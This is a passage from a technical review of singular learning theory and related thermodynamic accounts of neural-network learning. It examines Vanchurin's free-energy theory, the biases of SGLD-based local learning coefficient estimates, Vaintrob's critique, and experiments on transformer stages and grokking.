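F ≈ (1/2β) Σ log(1 + βgᵢ) − (N/2β) log 2π,

where N is the number of neurons. This formula does not split in general, as he notes. It does so approximately if the eigenvalues much larger than 1/β dominate the sum, because for them log(1 + βg) is close to log β + log g. At βg = 100 the error is only 0.01, but at βg = 1 it is 0.69. If N₊ is the number of large eigenvalues, the results are

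C ≈ −½ Σ log gᵢ + (N/2) log 2π (summed over the large eigenvalues)

U ≈ N₊/(2β).

Besides the quadratic approximation and the split itself, the theory assumes ergodicity, meaning that averages over time equal averages over the distribution.

### Vanchurin's numerical test

Vanchurin trained two networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Each had 854 neurons, of which 784 were inputs, 60 were hidden and 10 were outputs. The "deep" network had hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and the "shallow" one had a single hidden layer. All neurons used tanh. Training ran for 30,000 epochs (passes through the data) on 6,000 images, using SGD on the boundary loss. Adam gave essentially the same results.

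In the deep network, both losses fell, and the bulk loss stayed orders of magnitude below the boundary loss. Late in training, the boundary loss hardly changed for about 10,000 epochs and then dropped suddenly, while the bulk loss declined throughout. Vanchurin interprets the plateau as a saddle point with many nearly flat directions and concludes that the bulk loss is the better loss function because it has fewer such directions. In the three-neuron chain, however, the bulk loss can fall merely because the weights are redistributed between layers, which may explain part of its decline here. Vanchurin does not explain how he computed the bulk loss, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

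The theory predicts that the distribution of log gᵢ becomes skewed towards small values in networks that learn efficiently, and that depth promotes this skew. After 10,000 epochs, the skewness measure was −1.7 in the deep network and practically zero (−2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰) in the shallow one. This result agrees with the prediction, but it comes from one network of each kind, and a more skewed spectrum does not show that the deep network learned better.

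Vanchurin did not measure β directly. He located a gap in the eigenvalues of the deep network and assumed that it lay at a position where his theory of optimal architectures predicts a maximum:

log g = 3 log(−½ + √(¼ + 1/β)).

The reported values of β do not satisfy this formula.

| Epochs | Gap at log g | Reported β | β from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.3 | 1.37 | 1.47 |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
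| 10,000 | −3.0 | 1.47 | 1.99 |

Both versions of β rise during training, as the theory predicts, but neither fits the measured bulk loss. Only 70 of the 854 neurons receive connections, so at least 714 of the eigenvalues are exactly 1. In the quadratic approximation, each of these adds 1/(2(1 + β)) to U, so U should be at least 119 at β = 1.99 and larger at the other values of β. The measured bulk loss was far below the boundary loss, which cannot exceed 20 for a single image because the ten tanh outputs and their targets lie between −1 and 1.

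To compute the complexity C, Vanchurin summed over either the 20 largest eigenvalues or all except the 20 smallest. Both versions fell during training in nearly straight lines against log U, with slopes of 1.25 and 1.41. He considers this consistent with his "second law of learning", which says that total entropy never increases during learning. Total entropy is C plus a thermodynamic entropy, and he expects the two to fall at roughly the same rate. But by his own formula, the thermodynamic entropy has a slope of N₊/2 against log U, which is 10 for 20 large eigenvalues and 417 for 834, far steeper than the slopes of C. The agreement between the two versions of C is also weaker evidence than it seems. In a feedforward network the log gᵢ add up to zero, so the version that leaves out the 20 smallest eigenvalues depends only on those 20. The two versions therefore agree whenever the largest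 and smallest eigenvalues move apart by similar amounts.

### Comparison with singular learning theory

| | Lee and colleagues | Vanchurin | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is split | The Lagrangian of the training dynamics | The free energy of neuron states, at learning equilibrium | The free energy of the parameters, for large n |
| The two parts | Bulk (architecture) and boundary (data and loss) | Thermodynamic free energy A(β) and complexity term −C/β | Leading term and complexity term |
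| What β does | There is no β; γ = 1/η is friction | Sets the average bulk loss for fixed parameters | Sets how strongly the posterior favours parameters with low loss |
| What data enter | One example at a time, in the boundary part only | The values of the input and output neurons | All n examples through L_n(w), and the true distribution through λ |
| What has been measured | Nothing yet | Both losses, the eigenvalues and C, in small networks trained on MNIST | Prediction error in small linear networks, and estimates of λ in trained networks |

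Neither term of singular learning theory corresponds to the bulk part of the Lagrangian, because both depend on what the network has to learn. In the two-parameter tanh network, for example, λ changes when the target goes from zero to non-zero, but the bulk Lagrangian stays the same.

Vanchurin's free energy is mathematically closer. His formula U ≈ N₊/(2β) has the same form as the complexity term in the expected total loss of a regular model, d/(2β), with the number of steep directions N₊ in place of the number of parameters d. But these steep directions are changes in the neuron states rather than in the parameters.

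The quantities called "complexity" in the two theories also have opposite effects on the free energy. Vanchurin's C is part of an entropy, so a larger C means that the neuron states can vary more, and it lowers the free energy, whereas a larger λ in singular learning theory raises it. The fall in C that he observed is therefore not evidence that λ falls during training.

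## Estimating the complexity term and interpreting the estimate

To find out whether λ changes during training, researchers need a way to measure it in a trained network. The expected total loss provides one. Samples from the tempered posterior have a total loss of about n L_n(w₀) + λ/β, so subtracting the loss at the best parameter and multiplying by β leaves λ. Lau and colleagues apply this to the neighbourhood of a trained parameter w*, such as a training checkpoint:

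λ̂ = nβ (E_β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*))

The estimate uses Watanabe's choice of β = 1/log n, so nβ is 8,686 for 100,000 examples. If the loss is 0.4900 at the checkpoint and averages 0.4969 over the samples, λ̂ is 8,686 × 0.0069, or about 60. Errors are multiplied by the same factor, so an error of 0.001 in either loss changes λ̂ by 8.7.

### Sampling around a checkpoint

The theory keeps the samples near w* by confining them to a small ball, but a hard edge is awkward for a sampler that follows gradients. Lau and colleagues therefore replace the ball with a pull towards w* and sample from

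p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²).

A larger γ keeps the samples closer to the checkpoint. (This γ is unrelated to the friction in Lee and colleagues' equation.) The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the minibatch version of Langevin dynamics. One estimate takes five steps:

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Pick a minibatch of m training examples and compute the gradient g of its average loss at the current w.
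3. Change w by −(ε/2) · [nβ g + γ(w − w*)], where ε is the step size, and add Gaussian noise of variance ε to every parameter.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and discard the samples from the early period before the sampler has spread out.
5. Average the loss over the remaining samples, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

In a simple example, the model has a single parameter w, its loss has curvature 1, nβ = 8,686, ε = 10⁻⁵ and there is no pull. If w is 0.01 above the minimum, one step of the gradient moves it back by 0.0004, while the noise moves it by about 0.003 in a random direction. The noise is larger in any one such step, but over many steps the gradient keeps w within about 0.011 of the minimum. The average excess loss is then 0.000058, and multiplying it by nβ gives 1/2, the correct λ for one regular parameter.

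Each sampler step takes about as much compute as a step of SGD. In step 5, Lau and colleagues save more time by replacing the full training loss with the minibatch losses that the sampler already computes for the gradient. The errors in these losses average out over a long run. The baseline L_n(w*) needs more care because it is estimated only once, so its error doesn't average out. If the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 1, a baseline from one batch of 500 is typically off by 0.045, which would shift λ̂ by about 390.

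### How the settings bias the estimate

For a quadratic loss with its minimum at w*, one can calculate the effect of each setting. A parameter with curvature h contributes

½ · [nβh / (nβh + γ)] · [1 / (1 − c/2)] · [1 + ε(nβ)²σ²/(4m)]

to λ̂ in the long run, where c = ε(nβh + γ)/2 and σ² is the variance of a single example's gradient. Without bias, the contribution would be ½.

The first bracket comes from the pull and lowers the estimate. With γ = 100 and nβ = 8,686, a parameter with curvature 1 still contributes 0.49, but one with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.23 and one with curvature 0.0001 contributes only 0.004. The estimate therefore largely leaves out directions with curvature below γ/(nβ), which is about 0.01 here. Weakening the pull includes more of their contribution but makes sampling much slower. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the sampler takes about 2,000 steps to spread out along the direction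 with curvature 0.0001 with the pull and about 230,000 without it. If the run is too short, λ̂ is too low.

The pull also makes λ̂ depend on how the network is parameterized. Lau and colleagues prove that the local learning coefficient itself is unchanged by any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. But rescaling a ReLU unit's weights without changing the function changes the loss's curvatures relative to γ, and so can change λ̂.

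Finite steps spread the samples too widely, which raises the estimate (the second bracket). In the example with curvature 1, the effect is only 2%. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) tested this bias with larger steps on a quadratic loss. For two step sizes, the formula predicted 0.526 and 0.556, and the sampler gave 0.528 and 0.555.

Minibatch noise in the gradient acts like a higher temperature and also raises the estimate. With batches of 500 and σ² = 1, the third bracket is 1.38, so a parameter that should contribute 0.50 contributes about 0.70. Making the batch ten times larger or the step ten times smaller reduces the excess from 38% to about 4%.

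All of these biases depend on β. Raising β makes the sampler more sensitive to fine detail in the loss, but the minibatch bias grows as β², so the sampler needs a smaller step size. Lowering β widens the region the sampler explores, and if β is low enough, the sampler may reach another solution.

The estimate also has a bias that no sampler setting removes, because w* is in practice a minimum of the training loss and has already fitted some noise. In a regular model the noise cancels, because the samples scatter around the same minimum. In a singular model the checkpoint may have gained more from fitting noise than typical samples do, which raises λ̂ by β times the difference. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they use the data twice, but saw no adverse effects in their experiments.

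### Negative estimates

A learning coefficient is always positive, but λ̂ can be negative. This happens when the sampler finds parameters near w* with a lower loss than w* itself, so that the average in step 5 is below the baseline. Cai works out the extreme case of a loss that slopes steadily and has no curvature at all. If the slope is g, then

λ̂ = −(nβ)² ‖g‖² / γ.

With nβ = 8,686 and γ = 100, a gradient of norm 0.01 along a checkpoint's flat directions contributes −75 to λ̂. If the curved directions contribute 60, λ̂ is about −15.

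A negative estimate therefore usually means that training has not reached a minimum, although a faulty baseline can also produce one. The estimate can also be positive away from a minimum, if curvature outweighs the slope. Cai trained five small ReLU networks on MNIST for 100 epochs and estimated λ̂ at every checkpoint. The average was −3,161 after the first epoch, became positive between the eighth and ninth, and reached 253 at epoch 40 and 373 at epoch 100. At least part of the early rise comes from the slope levelling off, rather than from an increase in the learning coefficient, which measures the networks' complexity.

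Cai also recalculated the estimates with a different baseline, the lowest loss the sampler reached. The new estimates fell throughout training, from 235 at epoch 1 to 117 at epoch 40 and 91 at epoch 100. The samples were the same, so the choice of baseline alone determined whether the estimate rose or fell.

### Estimating λ from the variance

The variance of the total loss is about λ/β², so (nβ)² times the variance of L_n(w) also estimates λ. This estimate needs no baseline, since adding a constant to the loss doesn't change the variance. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* proposed the estimator in 2019 for losses computed on the full data set. When losses are computed on minibatches, the variance also includes the noise in each loss evaluation, which does not average out.

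Cai's method removes this noise by computing the loss on several independent minibatches at each sampled parameter. Because the parameter is fixed, these losses differ only through noise, and the method subtracts the corresponding variance from the total. Cai proves that the result is correct on average for any path the sampler takes. The proof requires fresh minibatches that are not used in the gradient steps, so the method cannot reuse the losses from those steps as Lau and colleagues do.

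To test it, Cai used two losses with λ = 1/2, added known noise to them and sampled at nβ = 10,000:

| Method | Loss w² | Loss w₁²w₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, with the true minimum as baseline | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Mean loss, with the lowest noisy loss as baseline | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance without correction | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance with noise removed | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The lowest of many noisy loss values is a poor baseline because it is well below the true minimum. A baseline that is only 0.001 too low adds 10 to λ̂. Evaluation noise contributes 6.25 to the uncorrected variance.

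The corrected value of 0.43 for w₁²w₂² is close to the 0.425 that a perfect sampler would give at this temperature. The crossing of the two lines lowers the estimate below the true λ of 1/2, and this effect fades very slowly as nβ grows. By Cai's formula for a pull centred on the crossing, the mean-loss estimate would come within 0.01 of 1/2 only at nβ ≈ 10⁴¹. So even with two parameters and no noise, λ̂ can differ noticeably from λ at any realistic data size.

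On the MNIST networks, removing the noise changed the apparent trend late in training.

| Epoch | Training loss | Variance without correction | Variance with noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 559 | 228 |

The corrected estimate reached its lowest point between epochs 37 and 49 in all five networks and then rose by 28–39%, while the uncorrected variance kept falling. At epoch 40, noise made up more than three-quarters of the uncorrected value. Cai repeated the measurement with four strengths of pull and found the same drop and rise in 19 of 20 cases.

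The rise is therefore reproducible, but probably not a rise in λ. A slope adds to the variance exactly as much as it subtracts from the mean-loss estimate, so the corrected variance also depends on how far the checkpoint is from a minimum. When Cai removed the linear part of the loss changes, the late rise disappeared. Cai therefore presents the method as a diagnostic at a chosen scale rather than a measurement of the learning coefficient. The method also does not correct the sampler's biases from step size and gradient noise.

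### Checks against known coefficients

Deep linear networks, which have no activation function between layers, allow a direct test of the estimate λ̂ because their exact λ is known. For the linear network with six hidden units in Watanabe's 2007 test, λ is 17 and half the number of parameters is 36, so an estimator that only counted parameters would be easy to detect. Lau and colleagues report that λ̂ was accurate when compared with exact values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters.

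This is good evidence that SGLD can work at scale despite its biases. But a linear network with an exactly low-rank target is a favourable case, because each component of the target is either exactly zero or clearly present. Networks with curved activation functions can have components of any size in between.

Exact values for such networks are rarer. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* offers a counting rule that gives an upper bound. Take H tanh units with one input and one output, and let the target be zero. Expanding each tanh in powers of x turns the output into

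x Σ a_j b_j − (x³/3) Σ a_j b_j³ + …,

where b_j is a unit's input weight and a_j its output weight. Every sum has to vanish for the output to be zero. The rule treats the sums as items for sale, priced at the power of b_j that they contain: 1, 3, 5 and so on. The budget is the number of input weights, and λ is at most half the number of items one can buy. With 128 units, 121 of the budget pays for the first eleven items (1 + 3 + … + 21), and the remaining 7 pays for 7/23 of the twelfth. That makes 11.3 items, so λ is at most 5.65.

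With one input, the bound agrees with the exact values. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes an exact formula for this network that also gives 5.65. With several inputs, the bound can be too high. For the linear network above, the bound is 18 and the exact value is 17.

### A network that learns zero

Dmitry Vaintrob, who also wrote *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, uses this same 128-unit network to argue that λ̂ generally does not measure λ. He accepts that the theory is correct for infinite data and that λ̂ measures something useful. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, he objects to the assumption that the geometry of a singularity determines the measured value.

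If it did, λ̂ should level off at λ as nβ grows. Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated under Gaussian inputs. The excess loss is then proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, so each polynomial is a separate mode with its own share of the loss. For input weights of size up to 1, the squared coefficient of the k-th polynomial falls roughly as e^(−π√k), and only odd k occur because tanh is odd.

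A mode affects the posterior only if its squared coefficient is larger than about 1/n. By this estimate, 2 odd modes matter at a thousand examples, 10 at a million and 22 at a billion, and the number grows as the square of log n. Since each mode adds at most about ½ to λ̂, Vaintrob expects λ̂ to grow in the same way, and the free energy to grow as the cube of log n instead of in proportion to log n. He sampled the network at a range of temperatures and found that λ̂ followed the square of the logarithm. He warns that sampling at low temperature is notoriously finicky and that the measurement could be flawed.

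Vaintrob took λ to be 64. Setting all 128 output weights to zero makes the output zero whatever the input weights are, so λ is at most half of 128. He believed that the singularity did not lower it further. Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on the theory, pointed out in a comment that the true value is much lower. Vaintrob accepted the correction but argued that the basic problem remained.

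Watanabe's paper helps explain the error by comparing a network that learns all its weights with one whose input weights are fixed at random values. The second network has λ = 64. Learning the input weights lowers λ because the posterior can then shrink them, which suppresses the high powers of b_j without any cancellation between units. Watanabe assumes uniform instead of Gaussian inputs, but this should not affect λ, which depends on the powers of the weights.

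The correction weakens the argument for this network but not for much wider ones. λ̂ cannot reach λ until about 2λ modes matter, and the decay rate gives a rough idea of how much data that takes:

| Hidden units | λ | Odd modes needed | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, with the mistaken λ | 64 | 128 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| 128 | 5.65 | 11 | 2 × 10⁶ |
| 1,024 | 16 | 32 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁹ |

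These figures leave out constant factors and could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. They are also lower bounds, because the modes are not independent. Still, the 128-unit network no longer clearly needs an astronomical amount of data, while a network with 10,000 units still clearly does. The growth of λ̂ with the square of log n is unaffected, because it occurs before λ̂ levels off.

The geometry that determines λ may be hard to see even after λ̂ has levelled off. In Watanabe's derivation of the bound, the best strategy for 128 units shrinks the input weights in proportion to n^(−1/46), so halving them takes 2⁴⁶ (about 70 trillion) times as much data.

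Watanabe draws the opposite lesson, that singularities play an essential role even in wide networks. His example has 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units. Its generalisation error is about 500,000/n with fixed input weights and at most 13,737/n with learned ones. The second figure comes from an approximation for very large widths, which does not apply here because it requires powers of very high order to matter. With 100 inputs there are already 171,700 different cubic terms per output, more than 10,000 units can cover. The counting rule gives a bound of 170,000/n for the same network. Learning the input weights still helps a great deal, but the guaranteed reduction in error is a factor of about three, rather than the thirty-six implied by Watanabe's figures.

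Both results also concern n far larger than the width. In Watanabe's formula for fixed input weights, each mode contributes to the error in proportion to nν/(nν + 1), where ν measures the mode's strength. Weak modes contribute almost nothing until n exceeds 1/ν, which is the effect Vaintrob describes.

Gerraty's other objection is that λ does not always grow with width. In a two-layer linear network it stops growing once the hidden layer is wide enough, and the same holds with a softmax output and in some ReLU networks. The amount of data needed to reach the limit therefore does not have to grow exponentially with width. Vaintrob agrees about linear networks. He regards them and models with roughly 20 parameters or fewer as the two exceptions where λ̂ does reflect a singularity. The accuracy tests on deep linear networks do not settle the dispute, because they cover a case he concedes.

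### Modular addition and low-rank matrices

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* gives two examples closer to practice. One is modular addition, in which a network learns to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Physicists have analysed this task with mean-field theory, which treats each neuron as responding to the average effect of all the others. According to Vaintrob, the theory makes exact predictions for Bayesian learning, and experiments confirm them. To first order, each neuron's weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the complexity term is a fixed amount per neuron. This amount is an integral over that distribution and is irrational, whereas λ is always rational. The prediction holds as long as n is below some exponential function of the number of neurons.

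His other example is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones, as in LoRA, a common method for fine-tuning models with less compute. A matrix's singular values measure the strength of its independent components. Singular learning theory gives a simple formula when some of these values are exactly zero and the rest are well above zero. In trained networks, however, most of them follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. If α is 0.4, the 500th value is 0.083 and the 1,000th is 0.063, so no natural cutoff separates present components from absent ones. Vaintrob reports that treating the small values as zero gives a free energy that grows with the wrong power of n. He considers this the more damaging example, but he doesn't show the calculation.

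As both examples illustrate, almost any small change to the loss removes an exact singularity. In the two-parameter tanh network, for instance, the singularity disappears when the target is not exactly zero. Real networks only approximate their targets, so Vaintrob expects that their λ at infinite data is usually close to the regular value and does little to explain the much lower estimates researchers obtain.

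### What λ̂ measures at a chosen scale

Whether or not it equals λ, λ̂ has an exact meaning. The expected total loss is the derivative of the free energy with respect to β, and it follows that

λ̂ = d/d(log β) [F_n(β) − nβ L_n(w*)],

where F_n(β) includes the pull towards w*. The estimate is therefore the rate at which the complexity cost grows as the posterior becomes more demanding about loss. Given perfect sampling, this holds for any model, any n and any β. In the singular limit the rate becomes constant, and the constant is λ.

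A loss with a near-singularity shows the difference. Let the excess loss be w⁴ + 0.001w². Its second derivative at the minimum is positive, so the model is regular and λ is 1/2. Without noise or a pull, λ̂ takes these values:

| nβ | λ̂ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.49 |

At nβ = 10,000 the estimate is close to 1/4, the learning coefficient of w⁴ alone. The limiting value of 1/2 would be misleading, since the quadratic term is undetectable with that much data. The estimate correctly describes the loss at the resolution the data allow, and its value comes from the singularity of w⁴, even though the true loss has no singularity.

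Vaintrob's position is compatible with this, since he thinks that singularities matter at fairly coarse scales and in small parts of a network, such as the few frequencies it uses for modular addition. He and Nina Panickssery have used λ̂ to compare networks that generalise on that task with networks that memorise it. But he rejects treating low values of λ̂ in general as evidence of singularities, because a very large number of slightly different curvatures can also produce low values.

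Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet study the dependence on scale within singular learning theory. They relate λ̂ to the modes in the data and to an effective loss, a version of the true loss that leaves out detail. The infinite-data limit of an effective loss can describe a network at finite data if the omitted modes are too weak to matter. Vaintrob replies that this approach still explains everything by the geometry of a loss surface and does not address his objection, which concerns the combined effect of very many parameters. The power-law matrices are hard to handle with an effective loss because there is no gap at which to cut off the modes.

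### Claims that depend on the singular limit

Checkpoints can be compared without taking the singular limit. If λ̂ is lower at one checkpoint than at another with the same n, β, pull and step size, the loss rises more slowly around the first checkpoint at that scale. The comparison requires both checkpoints to be near minima and the sampler to have had time to spread out. Repeating it at several temperatures, as researchers have done in a large language model, shows whether the order of the checkpoints depends on the scale.

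The growth of the free energy is linked to the loss on new data for every model and every n, so a slowly growing complexity term means good generalisation whether or not a singularity causes the slow growth. This link applies to the full posterior at β = 1, whereas researchers usually estimate λ̂ at a higher temperature and in a small neighbourhood.

Three uses of λ̂ do depend on the limit: treating 2λ̂ as a solution's fixed effective number of parameters, identifying the type of singularity from the value of λ̂, and comparing values from data sets of very different sizes. In Vaintrob's network, if the estimate had not yet levelled off, it would be more than twice as large at a billion examples as at a million, with the same architecture and target.

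Predictions of when the posterior will switch from one solution to another are especially sensitive to changes in λ̂ with scale, because they use λ log n as the complexity term. The actual term is the sum of λ̂ over all scales up to the current one. If λ̂ has grown as the square of log(nβ), that sum is only a third of λ̂ log(nβ). Treating the latest estimate as a constant would then triple the complexity term, and could place the predicted switch to a more complex solution far too late.

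## Experiments on whether the terms follow learning

The leading term follows learning trivially, because it is n times the loss and training lowers the loss. The open question is about the complexity term, and nearly all the evidence comes from estimating λ̂ at successive checkpoints of a training run. (Lee and colleagues have not yet tested their decomposition, and Vanchurin tested his theory on one small network of each kind.)

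### A standard for tracking learning

A useful measure should change when the network starts to compute something differently. It should also provide information that the loss curve doesn't, since the loss curve takes almost no extra computation to record. Ideally, the measure would change before the network's behaviour does, so that it could serve as a warning.

A correlation over a whole training run is weak evidence that the terms follow learning. Any two quantities that only rise or only fall during training have a rank correlation of 1 or −1, even if they are unrelated. Comparing turning points, or changes between neighbouring checkpoints, is more informative. Testing whether a measure predicts learning requires computing it from the checkpoints available so far and forecasting what comes next. To show that the geometry causes learning, an experimenter would have to change the geometry,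 hold other influences fixed and see whether learning changes too.

### The toy model of superposition

The clearest steps in λ̂ appear in a very small network called the toy model of superposition, which compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Only one input is non-zero in each example, so the network can store more than two inputs by giving each its own direction in the plane. Zhongtian Chen, Murfet and colleagues showed in 2023 that the directions form regular polygons. A square stores four of the inputs, a pentagon five and a hexagon all six. The researchers catalogued 18 low-loss arrangements, counting variants with different biases.

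Under SGD, the network stays in one arrangement for a while and then jumps to another. In one run it passed through two kinds of square before reaching a pentagon. The loss dropped and λ̂ rose at each jump, as they did in the other jumps that Chen and colleagues observed.

λ̂ changes when the computation changes, but the loss has a step at the same moment, so λ̂ adds little information beyond the loss curve here. Arrangements with lower loss also mostly have higher λ̂, so λ̂ will usually rise as a network's loss falls, whatever makes the network move between arrangements.

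Chen and colleagues also tested a numerical prediction from the free energy. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and a learning coefficient of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and a learning coefficient of 8.5. The bounded remainder in the free energy is 2.75 larger for the hexagon. The two free energies are therefore equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

which gives n ≈ 601. They sampled the posterior at sizes between 100 and 1,200 examples and found that it shifted from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600. Without the remainder, the predicted size would have been 445.

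This is a success for the theory, but a limited one. The prediction concerns the posterior as the number of examples grows, and it uses exact values of λ for solutions that were already known. It doesn't determine whether or when SGD will jump.

### Two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for similar stages in two transformers whose solutions nobody had catalogued. Transformers are networks in which components called attention heads move information between positions in a sequence. The first transformer they trained was a language model with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The second had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression. Each input sequence contained pairs (x, y) that followed a new noisy linear rule, and the network had to predict the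 next y from the earlier pairs. Using examples in the input this way, without changing the weights, is called in-context learning.

Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the curve of λ̂ and placed a boundary between stages wherever it was flat. They then looked for changes in the network's behaviour and internal structure in each stage.

| Model | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current token alone |
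| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses position and learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form; λ̂ falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Ignores the examples and predicts zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
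| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Copes less well with unusually large inputs; λ̂ falls |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | Many normalisation weights continue to shrink to zero; λ̂ falls |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change found |

The previous-token heads and induction heads form a circuit that continues repeated text. If the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", a previous-token head records at "urs" that the token before it was "D". When "D" appears again, an induction head finds that record and predicts "urs".

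Every change during training falls within some stage, because the stages cover the whole run, so the useful evidence is how closely changes line up with the boundaries between stages. Some changes line up well. The language model came closest to the pure one-token strategy at about the first boundary, where its predictions were within 0.3 nats (natural-log units of loss) of the best that strategy allows. Removing the position information made no measurable difference before that boundary but made the model perform worse after it. In the regression model, the average squared prediction reached its lowest value slightly after the first boundary.

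Hoogland and colleagues chose many of the behavioural tests to suit each model and searched for changes that coincided with the stages, so these matches are less surprising than if they had fixed the tests in advance. But they repeated both training runs with five random seeds and found the first four language stages and all five regression stages every time. In three of the language runs, the last stage split further, but the late estimates are noisy, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the extra boundaries.

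λ̂ also added something to the loss curve. The boundaries in the language model are not clearly visible in the loss, while two of the four boundaries in the regression model are. The position of a boundary depends on the amount of smoothing and the spacing of checkpoints. The boundary at step 126,000 needs a further choice because λ̂ falls on both sides of it. It is a pause in the decline rather than a turning point, so someone has to decide how flat the curve must be to count as a pause.

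The evidence that λ̂ changes beforehand is weaker. It fell at step 6,500 and the induction heads formed after step 8,500, but previous-token heads were already forming during that fall. In the second stage, before any measurable change in outputs or attention, the heads that later made up the circuit had also begun to write to and read from the same part of the network's internal state. That earlier sign came from measuring the heads' weights directly, and finding it required knowing which heads to look at. Hoogland and colleagues located all the boundaries after training, using the whole curve, so they did not test whether the boundaries could be forecast.

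The stages in which λ̂ falls are hard to explain. In the regression model, performance on typical sequences kept improving as λ̂ fell, so both terms of the free energy decreased together. In the two-solution example, by contrast, the network moves to a better-fitting solution with higher λ. If a later solution has both lower loss and lower λ, the expansion gives it the lower free energy whenever n is large enough to neglect the remainder, but doesn't explain why training went through the more complex solution first. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that part of the fall comes from normalisation weights that shrink to zero. The output then depends on only a few internal dimensions, and many parameters no longer affect it. They call a full explanation of these stages an open problem.

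They also compared λ̂ with the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, and with that matrix's largest eigenvalue. In the regression model, these two measures began to fall at about step 20,000 while λ̂ was still rising, and they revealed only one of the four boundaries. So λ̂ does not simply reproduce total curvature, but the difference need not come from singularities. Under their settings for this model, a direction of curvature h contributes about ½ · h/(h + 1) to λ̂ if the loss is quadratic. If one curvature falls from 100 to 50 and ten others rise from 0.1 to 1, the trace falls by 41, but λ̂ rises by about 2, because the steep direction still contributes nearly its maximum of ½ while the other ten contribute more than before. Distinguishing this effect from a real singularity would require the full set of curvatures.

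The experiment shows that λ̂ and behaviour change together, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) dropped the word "drives" from the title of the journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and their abstract describes the result as "suggestive evidence" of a link.

### Memorising and generalising

Modular addition allows a sharper comparison because two kinds of solution fit the training data equally well. A network can memorise the training sums or learn a rule that also works for new ones. If λ̂ measures complexity, it should be lower for the rule.

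Panickssery and Vaintrob tested this in 2023 on trained networks with roughly 500 to 8,000 neurons. For networks that had learned addition modulo p, λ̂ grew in proportion to p. To obtain networks that could only memorise, they replaced addition with a random operation on the same numbers. In these networks, λ̂ grew roughly as p² and, up to p = 25, was close to the number of memorised examples plus a constant. The memorising networks also had higher λ̂ than generalising networks of the same architecture.

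Different networks learned between four and seven copies of the addition circuit for the largest p, yet their values of λ̂ were within about 10% of each other. This suggests λ̂ measured something other than the number of active parts. The absolute values were less accurate, as the slope of λ̂ against p for the generalising networks was about twice the theoretical value for a single circuit. The comparison between generalising and memorising networks also involves two different tasks, and the two ranges of p barely overlap because the memorising networks were hard to train for large p.

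A stricter test follows one network through grokking, in which it memorises its training data early, performs poorly on new data for a long time and then abruptly generalises. The training loss is already low during the delay, so a measure that changed then would provide information that the loss does not.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 1,024 hidden units, which square their inputs, to add modulo 53. They trained on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the held-out sums increased. Its curve closely resembled that of the validation loss (the loss on the held-out sums), although they computed λ̂ from only the training sums. They saw similar curves with other moduli, widths, learning rates and strengths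 of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training.

By the standard set out above, this is a good result. λ̂ changed with the computation, showed something that training accuracy did not, and peaked before validation accuracy jumped. But one can recognise a peak only after the curve starts to fall, and an average over 100 runs does not show how reliably the peak would predict the jump in a single run. They also did not report testing whether λ̂ stays high, or also peaks, in networks that never generalise.

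Their main control also limits the claim, because a much simpler curvature measure would have given the same early signal. They estimated the trace of the second-derivative matrix, which followed λ̂ closely until the end of the transition and also peaked before generalisation. The two curves separated only after accuracy had levelled off, when λ̂ kept falling and the trace began to rise.

Cullen and colleagues also derived values of λ for their architecture, but these do not establish that the generalising solution is simpler. For the memorising solution, they treat the input weights as frozen and find that λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, where K is the number of hidden units. For the generalising solution they allow all weights to vary and obtain ½K(3p − 1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the figures are:

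| Solution | Theoretical λ |
|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | 27,136 |
| Generalising | 80,896 |

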